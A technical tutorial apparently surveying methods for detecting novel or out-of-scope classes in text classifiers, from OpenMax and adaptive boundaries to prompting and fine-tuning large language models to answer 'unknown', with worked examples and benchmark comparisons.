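An AUROC well below 0.5 usually means something is wrong with the test or the score, since reversing the ranking would give a better detector. Balachandran found an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents in which memos were supposed to be the novel class. The model had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference texts included them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the same detector reached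 0.911. The AUROC of the kNN score also rose, from 0.634 to 0.924.

A team can check for this mistake without retraining. If a linear classifier separates the withheld class from the known ones almost perfectly while every novelty score does badly, the class may have leaked into the reference texts. Balachandran tested this rule on 52 image settings, with cut-offs of 0.95 for the linear classifier and 0.65 for the best novelty score. It flagged 18 of the 20 settings with a deliberate leak and wrongly flagged one of the 32 clean settings, where the novel classes overlapped heavily with the known ones.

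Removing the suspected class from the reference texts and recomputing the scores was more reliable. After Balachandran did this, the rule flagged none of the 20 settings. The classifier has still trained on the class, so the new AUROC is not a fair measure of novelty detection, and a confirmed leak requires retraining.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Several causes can operate at once, so it's best to check for a leak first and then test each withheld class separately.

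| Symptom | Likely cause | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC is well below 50% | The withheld class is among the reference texts, or repetition lowers perplexity | Remove the class from the reference texts and score again; read the texts that score as most familiar |
| Missed texts have top probabilities near 100% | The classifier is confident far from its training texts | Compute kNN distances for the missed texts; large distances confirm the cause |
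| All scores are near chance on one withheld class | The embedding lacks the distinguishing features, or the scores don't use them | Train a linear classifier on half of that class and test it on the rest; if it also fails, try another encoder |
| Rejected known texts often have two high probabilities | The score measures difficulty | Recompute AUROC using only ambiguous known texts |
| Rejections jump after a new source is added | The background has shifted | Label a sample by hand and measure the classifier's accuracy on it |
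| Detection works on other datasets but not on withheld classes | The score responds to domain, not class | Compare the pre-trained and fine-tuned encoders on withheld classes from the same source |
| Accuracy rises during training while detection falls | Fine-tuning is mixing other domains with the known classes | Measure detection after each epoch, separately for near and far novelty |

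## Training a classifier to reject

Besides choosing a better novelty score, a team that can retrain its classifier can add an output for novel texts, draw a boundary around each known class, reshape the embedding, or train on texts that stand in for novel ones. No examples of the novel classes exist yet, so each method relies on an assumption about where novel texts will fall.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced for images in 2016, changes the classifier the least. It keeps the trained network and replaces only the softmax step with one that assigns a probability to a "novel" class as well as to the K known classes.

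1. For each known class, average the logits of the training texts that the network labels correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these texts is from its class average. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances, for example the top 20.
3. For a new text, use the fitted distribution to compute a number w for each of the highest-scoring classes. It is near 0 at an ordinary distance from the class average and near 1 if hardly any training text was so far away.
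4. Remove a share of each of these logits. The share is w for the top class and a decreasing fraction of w for the classes after it.
5. Add up the removed amounts to get the logit for "novel", then apply softmax to all K+1 logits.

In the first section, softmax labelled the article about closed schools as politics with a probability of 53%. Suppose w is 0.9 for politics and 0.8 for economy, and that economy, as the second class, loses only half of its w.

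| Output | Old logit | Share removed | New logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 2.0 | 90% | 0.2 | 7% |
| Economy | 1.5 | 40% | 0.9 | 15% |
| Technology | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Sport | −1.0 | 0% | −1.0 | 2% |
| Novel | none | none | 2.4 | 66% |

OpenMax assumes that novel texts produce unusual combinations of logits. If the article's logits looked like those of an ordinary politics story, w would be close to 0 and the article would keep its label. A few mislabelled training texts far from the class average can also stretch the tail and make real outliers look ordinary.

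Xu and colleagues compared OpenMax with a softmax threshold on CLINC150, with 75% of the intents known. OpenMax's F1 was 11 points higher on novel intents but 12.5 points lower on known ones.

### One yes-or-no output per class

DOC, the method of Shu and colleagues, passes each logit separately through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which gives each class its own probability between 0 and 1. The politics output trains on politics articles as positive examples and on all other articles as negative ones. Since the K probabilities don't have to sum to one, they can all be low.

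DOC then sets each class's threshold to 1 − 3σ, or to 0.5 if that is higher. To find σ, it treats the probabilities of the class's own training texts as the lower half of a bell curve centred on 1. If three training texts get 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, they fall short of 1 by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. σ is the square root of the average squared shortfall, about 0.13, which gives a threshold of about 0.60.

Now suppose politics has σ = 0.1 and economy has σ = 0.2. The politics threshold is 0.7. For economy, the formula gives 0.4, so the threshold is set to the minimum of 0.5. An article with 0.65 for politics and 0.45 for economy falls below both thresholds, and DOC rejects it if the other two outputs are also below theirs. If economy rises to 0.55, DOC accepts the article because one class has passed its threshold. It then assigns the article to politics, the class with the highest probability, even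 though politics is still below its own threshold.

Fitting σ to training texts instead of held-out ones can make the threshold too strict. If the training texts all get probabilities of about 0.99, σ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.97, so DOC would reject a new politics article that it gives a probability of 0.95.

DOC detects a novel text only if the text fails all K tests. The negative examples for politics come only from sport, economy and technology, so training never requires the politics output to be low for an article about a disease. Each output also still divides the embedding space with a flat boundary, and the side assigned to its class extends without limit, so much of the open-space risk remains.

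### A radius for each class

*Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (ADB) limits each class to a ball. It first fine-tunes BERT on the known classes in the ordinary way and uses the mean embedding of each class as its centre. It then freezes the embeddings and learns one radius per class. Training texts outside their class's ball increase the radius, and those inside decrease it.

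Suppose a bank's assistant knows two intents, and their embeddings have two dimensions.

| | Lost card | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Radius | 1 | 2 |
| Distance of query A, at (0.6, 0.6) | 0.85 | 3.45 |
| Distance of query B, at (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Query A is inside the first ball, so the system labels it "lost card". Query B is outside both balls, so the system rejects it. If both classes had a radius of 2, the system would label query B "lost card" too. Separate radii let a class with varied wording cover more space than one whose queries are alike.

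The loss is the average gap between the radius and the distances of the class's training texts from its centre. It is smallest when the radius equals the median distance, which would leave half of the training texts outside. A system that rejected half of all known texts could not have an F1 on known classes above 67%, yet ADB reaches 85% on CLINC150 with half the intents known. A likely reason is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout scatters the embeddings and so enlarges the radius. It is off when the classifier is in use, so the embeddings are less scattered and more of them fit inside.

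ADB needs no novel texts for training and no threshold set by hand. It assumes that the texts of each known class form a roughly round cluster, and that novel texts fall outside the balls drawn around these clusters. A request to freeze a card may fall inside the "lost card" ball, and shrinking the ball enough to reject it would also reject some requests about lost cards.

### Contrastive training

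A tight boundary is only possible if the embeddings of each class are close together. Contrastive training aims for this directly. For each text in a batch, it raises the similarity s to texts of the same class and lowers the similarity to all others. With one other text of the same class in the batch, the loss is

loss = −log(exp(s_same/τ) / sum of exp(s/τ) over all the other texts)

where τ is a temperature. Suppose a text has a similarity of 0.8 to the one from its own class and 0.6 and 0.1 to two texts from other classes, with τ = 0.1. The fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If training pushes the 0.6 down to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.003.

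Training that draws each known class together relies on novel texts falling in the gaps between classes, but the loss includes no novel texts, so it does nothing to keep them out of the known classes. For example, if training draws together all queries that mention a card and a problem, it also draws in queries about card problems that the system does not support.

KNNCL combines contrastive training based on nearest neighbours with a density score similar to the local outlier factor. DeepUnk, an earlier method, uses the same kind of density score but trains with a loss that enforces a margin between classes. Both did well on CLINC150 and poorly on StackOverflow, as the comparison below shows.

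### Ellipsoids and artificial novel texts

A class may vary a lot in one direction and little in another. A ball large enough to hold the class then also covers empty space on either side. Zou and colleagues replace the ball with an ellipsoid in a method called EliDecide. They first apply contrastive training to BERT, then learn a matrix A for each class that stretches and rotates its boundary. A text with embedding z is inside the boundary of a class with centre c if

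‖A(z − c)‖ ≤ Δ

where Δ is the average distance of the class's training texts from the centre. With Δ = 1 and a matrix that halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, the ellipsoid extends 2 units along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. A text 1.5 units away along the first axis is inside, and one 0.8 units away along the second is outside, although it is closer to the centre.

Two losses adjust the matrix. The expansion loss applies to known texts outside their class's ellipsoid and pushes the boundary out until it encloses them. The contraction loss applies to artificial novel texts and pulls the boundary in. With Δ = 1 and a strength setting β of 0.5, an artificial text inside the ellipsoid, at a transformed distance of 0.4, has a loss of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. An artificial text outside it, at a distance of 2, still has a loss of 0.18, so the boundary keeps a margin from it.

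The artificial texts are weighted averages of embeddings from different known classes. One might be 90% "declined payment", 7% "forgotten passcode" and 3% "order a card". The weights are random, but one is usually much larger than the rest, so the average falls near the edge of that class, where the boundary most needs adjusting.

EliDecide scales every real embedding to length 1, but its published formula does not rescale the mixtures. An average of different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1. For example, an equal mixture of two embeddings at right angles has a length of 0.71. The boundary therefore contracts partly in response to points where no real text can fall. Mixtures also represent only new text that lies between known classes, and a request for food sent to a bank's assistant may not lie between any two banking intents.

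To decide whether to reject a text, EliDecide finds the nearest class centre and checks only that class's ellipsoid. Zou and colleagues infer that a text outside this ellipsoid is outside all the others too, but this can be false when ellipsoids are long. Suppose one ellipsoid is centred at (0, 0) and extends 3 units along the first axis, while another is centred at (4, 0) and extends 1 unit. A text at (2.5, 0) is inside the first ellipsoid, but the system rejects it because it is closer to the second centre and outside the second ellipsoid. Checking every ellipsoid, as ADB checks every ball, would fix this with little extra computation.

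Zou and colleagues tested EliDecide against nine earlier methods, all with BERT and on the same software platform, with five random seeds per setting. Averaged across the three proportions of known classes, the improvement was between 0.54% and 2.66%, depending on the dataset and measure. Compared with the methods that learn ball-shaped boundaries, EliDecide improved mainly when 25% or 50% of the classes were known.

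An ellipsoid also has far more parameters than a ball. With 768-dimensional embeddings, the matrix A has 589,824 entries per class, whereas a ball has one radius. For a class with 100 training texts, that is too little data to determine all of these entries, so much of the shape depends on the artificial texts and on where training starts. EliDecide removes the need to set a threshold by hand, but the team still has to choose β, the number of classes in each mixture and how uneven the weights are.

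### Several clusters per class

A single boundary, like a single class mean, suits a class poorly if its texts form separate groups. Xu and colleagues split each intent into two clusters and give each cluster its own boundary. They don't train the encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model with 22 million parameters that turns each query into 384 numbers.

The radius of a cluster is μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its training texts' distances from the centre. The distance accounts for how much each of the 384 numbers varies within the cluster. For a new text, the system divides the distance from each centre by that cluster's radius and rejects the text if the smallest ratio is above 1.

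A cluster with μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.2 has a radius of 1.1 when λ = 0.5, the value used for CLINC150, and 1.2 when λ = 1, the value used for StackOverflow and BANKING77. If a query is at a distance of 1.15, the system rejects it when λ = 0.5, because the ratio of distance to radius is 1.05, and accepts it when λ = 1, because the ratio is 0.96.

These settings can explain why the method recognizes known requests poorly. If the distances follow a bell curve, 31% of a cluster's own training texts lie beyond μ + 0.5σ and 16% lie beyond μ + σ. Some of these texts will fall inside another cluster, and the system rejects the rest. It probably rejects a larger share of new queries, because it estimates 384 variances for each CLINC150 cluster from only about 45 training queries, and the estimates fit those queries better than new ones. The method has a lower known F1 than DA-ADB, a refinement of ADB,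 in eight of nine combinations of dataset and share of known classes.

Xu and colleagues credit the clusters for the high novel F1, but they did not test the method with one cluster per intent. They did test other encoders, and replacing MiniLM with SmolLM, a larger language model with 135 million parameters, lowered novel F1 on StackOverflow from 90% to 56% when half the classes were known. A larger encoder is therefore not always better. MiniLM's developers trained it to place sentences with similar meanings close together, which may matter more than its size or the number of clusters.

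### Comparing texts in pairs

Qin and colleagues treat classification as deciding whether two texts belong to the same class. They pair each training text with a random text from its own class, labelling the pair 1, and with a random text from another class, labelling the pair 0. The network learns from these pairs to estimate the probability that two texts share a class.

To classify a new text, the system compares it with m stored examples of each known class, which gives m probabilities per class. It drops the highest and lowest and averages the rest. If five stored politics articles give 0.20, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the average for politics is 0.80. The system rejects the text if no class's average reaches the threshold, which Qin and colleagues fit the same way DOC does.

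The tests used Chinese news from THUCNews and headlines from HuffPost, with ten topics in each. The F1 scores are averages over the known classes and the novel one. The last three columns show results for the better of the two networks.

| Dataset and known topics | DOC | 1 stored text per class | 15 stored texts | 100 stored texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THUCNews, 3 known | 66.6% | 77.1% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
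| THUCNews, 5 known | 67.0% | 80.8% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| THUCNews, 7 known | 69.2% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| HuffPost, 3 known | 54.0% | 61.6% | 63.2% | 65.4% |
| HuffPost, 5 known | 53.1% | 66.8% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| HuffPost, 7 known | 58.6% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 71.8% |

Even with one stored text per class, pairwise matching beat DOC by 6 to 14 points. Going from 15 to 100 stored texts added at most about 2 points and sometimes lowered the score. The networks were trained on 15,000 texts per topic for THUCNews and 3,000 for HuffPost, and they used word vectors instead of a pre-trained language model. The lead may be larger or smaller with BERT or with only 100 training texts per class.

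The method assumes that what makes two texts match in the known classes also makes them match in new ones. With three known topics, training covers only three pairs of different topics, compared with 21 for seven topics. The network may learn that any two articles about money match, and then match a story about the cost of a pandemic with ordinary economy stories.

The better network also requires more computation. It reads both texts together from its first layer, so a team can't process the stored queries in advance. For 150 intents with 15 stored queries each, it would have to run 2,250 times for every new query. The other network processes each text separately, so a team can store the results for the known examples. Its scores with 15 stored texts were usually 1 to 3 points lower.

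### Placeholder classes

A classifier can learn a placeholder, an extra output for texts from no known class, without training on any novel texts. It is trained to give the correct class the highest logit and the placeholder the second highest. For example, a politics article might get 4 for politics, 2 for the placeholder and 1 for economy. If a COVID-19 article gets only 1.5 for politics but 2 for the placeholder, the classifier reports it as novel. This works if novel texts lower the logits of the known classes but barely change the placeholder's. A novel article full of politicians' names would probably still get a high politics logit and be misclassified as politics.

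Most versions also train the placeholder on artificial novel texts. Mixing embeddings, as EliDecide does, takes little compute but can cause a problem in news classification. A story about the government's budget may lie halfway between politics and economy. If a team uses mixtures of politics and economy embeddings as novel examples, the classifier learns to reject such stories, and its false alarms will fall mostly on the ambiguous texts that already cause the most trouble for softmax.

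Another approach changes the training texts. *Open Set Relation Extraction via Unknown-Aware Training* (2023) does this for classifiers that name the relation between two people, places or organisations in a sentence. It makes small changes at critical points in the training sentences, chosen so that the model is likely to mistake the result for a known relation. For example, changing "founded" to "visited" in "she founded the company" leaves most of the sentence intact but removes the relation. According to the paper, this detected unknown relations better than any previously reported method, without harming the classification of known ones.

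*Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (2022) is more sceptical, arguing that perturbation and sampling in the embedding space suit text poorly because text consists of discrete words. It uses a language model to write complete novel examples and trains the classifier to be less confident on them. The two papers are compatible if the best approach depends on the task. A relation often depends on a single verb, but a news topic depends on words throughout the article, so changing a few of them rarely produces a new topic.

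Known classes can also stand in for unknown ones. In *Beyond the Known*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) give a language model a random subset of the known labels and train it to answer "unknown" when the text's correct label is missing.

### Training on real outliers

Some teams have real texts from outside the known classes, such as old requests that an assistant could not handle. They can label these as an extra class, or train the classifier to give them equal probabilities for all known classes. In the second case, the loss for an outlier is the average of −log p_i over the K known classes. With four classes, the loss is lowest when each class gets 25%, where it equals log 4, or 1.39. An outlier with 85% for politics and 5% for each other class has a loss of 2.29. The team multiplies this loss by a weight it chooses and adds it to the usual loss for texts from known classes.

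Training on outliers helps when they resemble the novel texts that will arrive later. In tests by Larson and colleagues, adding another 150 real out-of-scope queries helped BERT far more than adding thousands of Wikipedia sentences. A classifier can reject the Wikipedia sentences on style alone.

The set of outliers may also contain texts from known classes. For example, if the outliers are requests that an earlier version of an assistant failed to handle, and 10% of them are ordinary requests it misheard, the classifier learns to reject requests like these. Reading a sample of a few hundred outliers would reveal contamination on that scale.

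### BOLT and the question of overfitting

Most of these methods were introduced with tests on two or three datasets that their inventors chose. *BOLT* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a different group than the one behind pairwise matching, compared 22 methods on 12 public datasets from various domains. Fifteen perform open-set classification and seven perform category discovery.

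BOLT varies both the share of classes that are known and the share of texts that are labelled. Reducing the known classes from 75% to 25% makes the novel texts more varied. Reducing the labelled share from 100% to 10% leaves a class of 600 texts with 60 labelled ones for estimating a centre, a radius or a threshold. A method that does well with few known classes may fail with few labels, and tests that always use every label would not reveal this.

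The benchmark's main conclusion is that most current methods tend to overfit the training distribution and struggle to generalise to unseen classes. Its lightweight variants based on large language models looked promising compared with the earlier open-set methods. Some of the benchmark's researchers also developed the method in *Beyond the Known*, so an independent comparison of the two approaches would be useful.

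Xu and colleagues' results partly test the conclusion about overfitting. These are novel F1 scores with half of the classes known. The first row is for a system that labels everything "novel".

| Method | CLINC150 | StackOverflow | BANKING77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "novel" | about 75% | about 67% | about 67% |
| Softmax threshold | 63.7% | 26.9% | 46.3% |
| OpenMax | 82.2% | 46.1% | 55.0% |
| DOC | 87.5% | 71.2% | 72.7% |
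| DeepUnk | 87.5% | 35.8% | 67.8% |
| KNNCL | 87.9% | 8.5% | 67.2% |
| ADB | 88.6% | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| DA-ADB | 90.1% | 88.9% | 79.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 92.0% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

On CLINC150, the five methods from DOC to DA-ADB score within 3 points of each other. On StackOverflow, their scores range from 8.5% to 88.9%, and half of the eight methods do worse than a classifier that rejects every input. A team that compared the methods only on CLINC150 could easily pick one that fails on its own data.

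KNNCL accepted almost every text on StackOverflow. Its overall accuracy was 45%, about what a good classifier that never rejects would get when half of the texts are novel. DeepUnk also failed on this dataset. Both methods detect novelty by local density but train their embeddings differently, so the density step or its threshold is a more likely cause of the failures than contrastive training.

Classifiers that performed well on known classes could still perform poorly on novel ones. On BANKING77 with 75% of intents known, the softmax threshold, OpenMax, DOC, ADB and DA-ADB had F1 scores of 84% to 86% on known classes but 46% to 69% on novel ones.

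These results are consistent with BOLT's claim that many methods generalise poorly to new classes, but they don't establish that overfitting is the reason. A new class can overlap with a known one even if the model has not overfitted, and banking intents overlap a lot. If overfitting were the main cause, detection should get worse as training continues. Uppaal and colleagues found that detection of new HuffPost topics improved, though detection of texts from other datasets got worse.

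There is better evidence of overfitting to the wording of known classes. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches*, built new test sets whose inputs differ in form from the training data. Several open-world classifiers that did well on the usual test sets did poorly on these. A tight boundary makes this worse, because a customer's message reporting a lost card may fall outside it if the wording is unusual.

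A team can distinguish overfitting from overlap by measuring how well the classifier detects a withheld class after each pass through the training data. If detection improves and then worsens while the training loss keeps falling, stopping earlier will help. If detection is poor throughout, the team needs a different encoder or examples closer to the boundary.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on how many texts each class has, how many classes there are and whether real outliers are available. The numbers in this table are rough guides, since no study has measured where one method starts to outperform another.

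| Situation | Reasonable first choice | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 texts per class | A frozen sentence encoder, one centre per class and one radius rule for all classes | Estimates of spread from so few texts are unreliable |
| About 100 texts per class and dozens of classes | ADB or DA-ADB | Known requests in unusual wording may fall outside the boundary |
| Several hundred texts per class, with uneven spread | Ellipsoids | Gains over balls are small, and artificial novel texts may not resemble real ones |
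| Classes with clearly separate subgroups | Several clusters per class | Small clusters and a narrow radius cause many false alarms |
| Three to ten classes with thousands of texts each | Pairwise matching | The cost rises with the number of classes and stored texts |
| A few hundred real outliers from the system's own users | An extra class or outlier training | New kinds of request may not resemble past ones |
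| Only outliers from an unrelated source | A boundary method, without the outliers | Unrelated outliers mostly teach differences in style |

If there are only two or three known classes, mixing them produces little variety, so artificial embeddings are a weak basis for a boundary.

Retraining is worthwhile only if it works better than using a score computed from the existing classifier. The team can withhold several classes that resemble the ones it expects to encounter, train each candidate without them, and compare its novel F1 and known F1 with those of a softmax threshold and kNN. If a boundary method catches 5 percentage points more of the novel texts but also rejects 10 points more of the known ones, adjusting the threshold on the existing classifier may give the same tradeoff without retraining.

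## Using large language models to recognise unknown classes

A fine-tuned classifier learns a class such as "lost card" only from its training examples. A large language model can also use the name of the class, because its pre-training data includes many texts about lost cards. It can compare a query with a list of class names and answer that none fits, even without labelled examples. A team can prompt a model with the known labels, fine-tune it to answer "unknown", or keep the existing classifier and send the language model only the texts it classifies with low confidence.

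### Prompting with the known labels

The prompt usually has these parts:

1. A description of the task.
2. The K known labels, perhaps with a definition or a few examples of each.
3. An extra answer, such as "unknown", for texts that match none of the labels.
4. The format of the answer.
5. The text to classify.

For the news classifier, the prompt would list politics, sport, economy and technology and tell the model to answer "unknown" if an article fits none of them. In a conversation, a message such as "the same for Friday" may be impossible to classify without the messages before it. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) therefore includes the preceding utterances in its prompt. It uses Mixtral 8x7B, LLaMA-3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

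This method has no rejection threshold, so the prompt must be worded to make the model reject texts from unknown classes. In *Prompting for the Unknown*, Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) compared two wordings on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. They either asked for the class and added "If unsure, answer unknown", or first asked in a separate prompt whether the text was an outlier. With 20% of the classes unknown, the separate question caught more novel texts but also raised more false alarms. It had the best F1 for novel texts when the prompt contained no examples of unknown classes. It also takes two prompts to classify a text instead of one.

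A model may also give an answer that is not on the list. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known: Investigating LLMs Performance on Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, put all 150 CLINC150 intents in the prompt, and ChatGPT made up a new intent for about 8.5% of the test queries. Such an answer can be useful because it may name the new class, and Costache and colleagues ask for such names in one of their prompts. But software that expects one of K+1 answers needs a way to handle it. Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, avoided the problem by presenting each intent as a tool, adding another tool named "fallback", and requiring the model to call one of them.

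### What happens as the label list grows

Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT, then running on a GPT-3.5 model, performed poorly. On BANKING77 with half the intents known, it rejected 22% of the queries from withheld intents, while UniNL, a fine-tuned encoder with a nearest-neighbour score, rejected 78%.

Sali and Toraman later ran similar tests with GPT-4o. These are the shares of novel queries that each model rejected on CLINC150 with only the intent names in the prompt.

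| Known labels in the prompt | GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, Sali and Toraman |
|---|---|---|
| About 38 | 58% | 87% |
| About 75 | 37% | 82% |
| About 113 | 33% | 79% |

GPT-3.5 lost 25 points as the list tripled, and GPT-4o lost 9. The two columns aren't strictly comparable. The prompts differed, and Wang and colleagues lengthened the list by moving intents from the novel group to the known one, while Sali and Toraman kept the same 38 novel intents throughout. Sali and Toraman's column is therefore better evidence of the effect of a longer list.

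A longer list of labels can hurt performance for two reasons. The model may overlook part of a long prompt, as Wang and colleagues observed. Each added label also gives a novel query another label it might nearly fit, which affects every method. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues kept 20 novel intents and varied the number of known ones. The table gives the share of novel queries rejected.

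| Known intents | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, five examples per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 89% | 91% |
| 10 | 52% | 80% | 89% |
| 20 | 49% | 66% | 88% |
| 30 | 31% | 48% | 78% |
| 40 | 32% | 33% | 77% |

UniNL doesn't use a prompt, but its score still fell by 14 points when the number of known intents rose from 5 to 40. Crowding among the classes could explain a similar drop in GPT-3.5's score, but not a drop of 41 or 56 points.

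With 40 known intents, giving GPT-3.5 five examples of each raised its accuracy on known queries from 67% to 87%, the same as UniNL's. Its rejection of novel queries barely changed with five examples, although it rose to 46% with one example per intent. Perhaps a few examples clarify what each label means, while more examples show how varied the wording under a label can be and so make the model more likely to choose a known label.

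GPT-4o showed the same trade-off on BANKING77. With half the intents known, giving it ten examples per known intent raised its F1 on known intents from 77% to 91% but cut its recall on novel queries from 66% to 55%. On CLINC150, adding examples improved both scores. BANKING77's withheld intents are similar to its known ones, so examples of a known intent often resemble queries from a withheld one. Sali and Toraman also suspect that some examples in the dataset are mislabelled.

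Claude Haiku 4.5 had all 150 labels in its prompt when Rodrigues and Vas measured the 85.6% out-of-scope recall described earlier. That test didn't use withheld intents, so the figure doesn't belong in the table above, but it shows that a small commercial model can reject most novel queries even with 150 labels in its prompt. The long list may have reduced Haiku's accuracy on in-scope queries. When Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two lists of 75, Haiku classified about 94% of queries correctly with either list, compared with 89.2% of in-scope queries with the full list. The split test contained no out-of-scope queries, which could account for some of the difference.

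A short list of labels does not help if the labels are awkward. On ATIS, a collection of flight enquiries with 26 intents, Haiku reached 84.1% and a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 95.9%. ATIS has compound labels such as flight plus airfare, and Haiku often answered with a plausible combination other than the official one.

All the models in these tests predate 2026. GPT-4o's losses were smaller than GPT-3.5's, which shows how quickly such results go out of date, and none of these figures is a limit on what current models can do.

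### Giving the model fewer labels to compare

If long lists of classes cause trouble, a team can shorten the list for each text. Sali and Toraman used an embedding model to pick the five intents closest to a query and gave GPT-4o only those. When the prompt contained only intent names, this lowered the recall of novel queries on all six of their datasets, by up to 8 points. When the prompt also contained examples, it raised recall on all six, by up to 12 points. The five closest intents will all look plausible by name, so the model may need examples to recognise that none fits, though Sali and Toraman leave the explanation open.

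Their most successful method reduces the list to one label. A small classifier built on a version of DistilRoBERTa predicts an intent. The language model then receives up to 45 examples of that intent and either confirms the label or rejects the query as novel. Here is the recall of novel queries on CLINC150 with 75 known intents.

| Model | All labels, names only | All labels, ten examples each | Checking one proposed label |
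|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 87.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54.8% | 86.4% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.5% | 56.8% | 95.1% |

The three models differed by up to 30 points when given the full list of labels, but by less than 2 when given one label to check, with known F1 at about 95% for all three. Checking one label also makes the prompt much shorter. CLINC150 queries average about 8 words, so ten examples for each of 75 intents take about 6,200 words, while 45 examples of one intent take fewer than 400.

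The prompt's wording still acts as a threshold. On BANKING77, making GPT-4o's checking prompt more sceptical raised novel recall from 63% to 84% and lowered known F1 from 93% to 90%. But a team can't tune wording as finely as a numerical threshold, and it has to measure the effect of every change on validation texts.

The method depends on the small classifier to label known queries. If the classifier picks the wrong intent for a known query, the language model can accept that intent or mark the query as novel, but it can't supply the right label.

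### Fine-tuning a model to answer "unknown"

Ordinary training texts all belong to known classes, so the correct answer for them is never "unknown". UnLLM, a method by Chen and colleagues, creates examples with that answer from the same texts by listing only a random subset of the known labels in each training prompt. When the text's own label is missing from the list, the correct answer is "unknown".

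Take a story about the government's budget with the label politics, and suppose each prompt lists two of the four topics.

| Labels in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Politics, sport | Politics |
| Politics, economy | Politics |
| Politics, technology | Politics |
| Sport, economy | Unknown |
| Sport, technology | Unknown |
| Economy, technology | Unknown |

One labelled story provides up to six training examples, half of them with the answer "unknown". These are real texts, so they avoid the main weakness of artificial novel examples made by averaging embeddings. When the classifier is in use, the prompt lists all four topics. An article about COVID-19 then resembles the budget story in the fifth row because its correct label is not in the list.

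The size of the subset determines how often the correct answer is "unknown". If a prompt lists m of the K labels, chosen at random, the text's own label is missing with probability 1 − m/K. This is 50% with two of four labels and 25% with three of four. Small subsets provide many "unknown" answers but differ more from the full list used later. With 150 intents, a list of 149 is almost identical to the full list, but only one prompt in 150 would have the answer "unknown". With the full list, no training text can have that answer, so the model has to generalise from shorter lists.

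The fourth row of the table shows another difficulty, a budget story that fits economy quite well but must be answered "unknown" because the annotators chose politics. Training on such cases teaches the model to reject texts that nearly fit a known class, which it must do to detect near novelty. It could also make the model reject ambiguous texts from known classes, as training on mixed embeddings can.

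Chen and colleagues report that UnLLM consistently outperformed the best earlier methods on six benchmarks. Besides using label subsets, UnLLM optimises the model's representations, logits and inference for the unknown class, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of label subsets.

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two prompts for each training query. One prompt listed the three intents that a small classifier ranked as most likely, with the correct intent as the answer. The other listed three random wrong intents, with "out of scope" as the answer. They needed only five queries per intent, or 420 training examples for the 42 intents in their own dataset of customer requests.

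On this dataset, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70% with almost no change in precision. Accuracy on known requests rose from 77% to 86%, but it fell by 0.2 to 6.3 points on three public datasets. The random wrong intents used in training are also easier to rule out than those the model is given in use, when a novel query comes with the three known intents most similar to it. Training with similar but wrong intents would match actual use better.

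In *Few-Shot Open-Set Classification via Reasoning-Aware Decomposition*, Singh and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor supervised fine-tuning alone was enough for small language models to generalise reliably when given few examples.

### Sending only uncertain texts to the language model

Most requests to an assistant are routine, and a small classifier handles them well. Zaera and colleagues therefore call the language model only when the small one seems unsure. Their system, UDRIL, works like this:

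1. DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, gives each known intent a probability.
2. A clustering method tries to rebuild the query's embedding from reference points learned on the training queries. The error of this reconstruction is the novelty score.
3. If the error is at or below a threshold, the system keeps DistilBERT's label.
4. Otherwise Llama 3.1 8B receives descriptions of DistilBERT's three most likely intents and either chooses one or answers "out of scope".

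Zaera and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and also tried sending on every query. More queries are sent on when the threshold is lower. The public datasets come from live chatbots for a mattress retailer, a fitness supplement shop and a gaming site. The table gives F1 scores.

| Queries sent to Llama | Public average, not fine-tuned | Public average, fine-tuned | Own data, not fine-tuned | Own data, fine-tuned |
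|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 60.7% | 72.2% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| More | 62.4% | 75.2% | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| Many | 62.8% | 76.1% | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| All | 62.3% | 75.7% | 74.8% | 85.0% |

With the fine-tuned model, sending on every query gave slightly worse results than sending on many, so routing did not reduce accuracy. With the original model, each additional query sent on made the results on the company's own data worse. On average across the public datasets, fine-tuning also mattered far more than routing. Without fine-tuning, the system scored below the 67.3% that a conventional few-shot classifier reached in an earlier study. The best average with fine-tuning was 76.1%, compared with 74.5% for Claude 3 Haiku alone and 75.2% for the best earlier method, a two-step procedure with Mistral 7B. A lead of about one point over three datasets is too small to settle which method is better.

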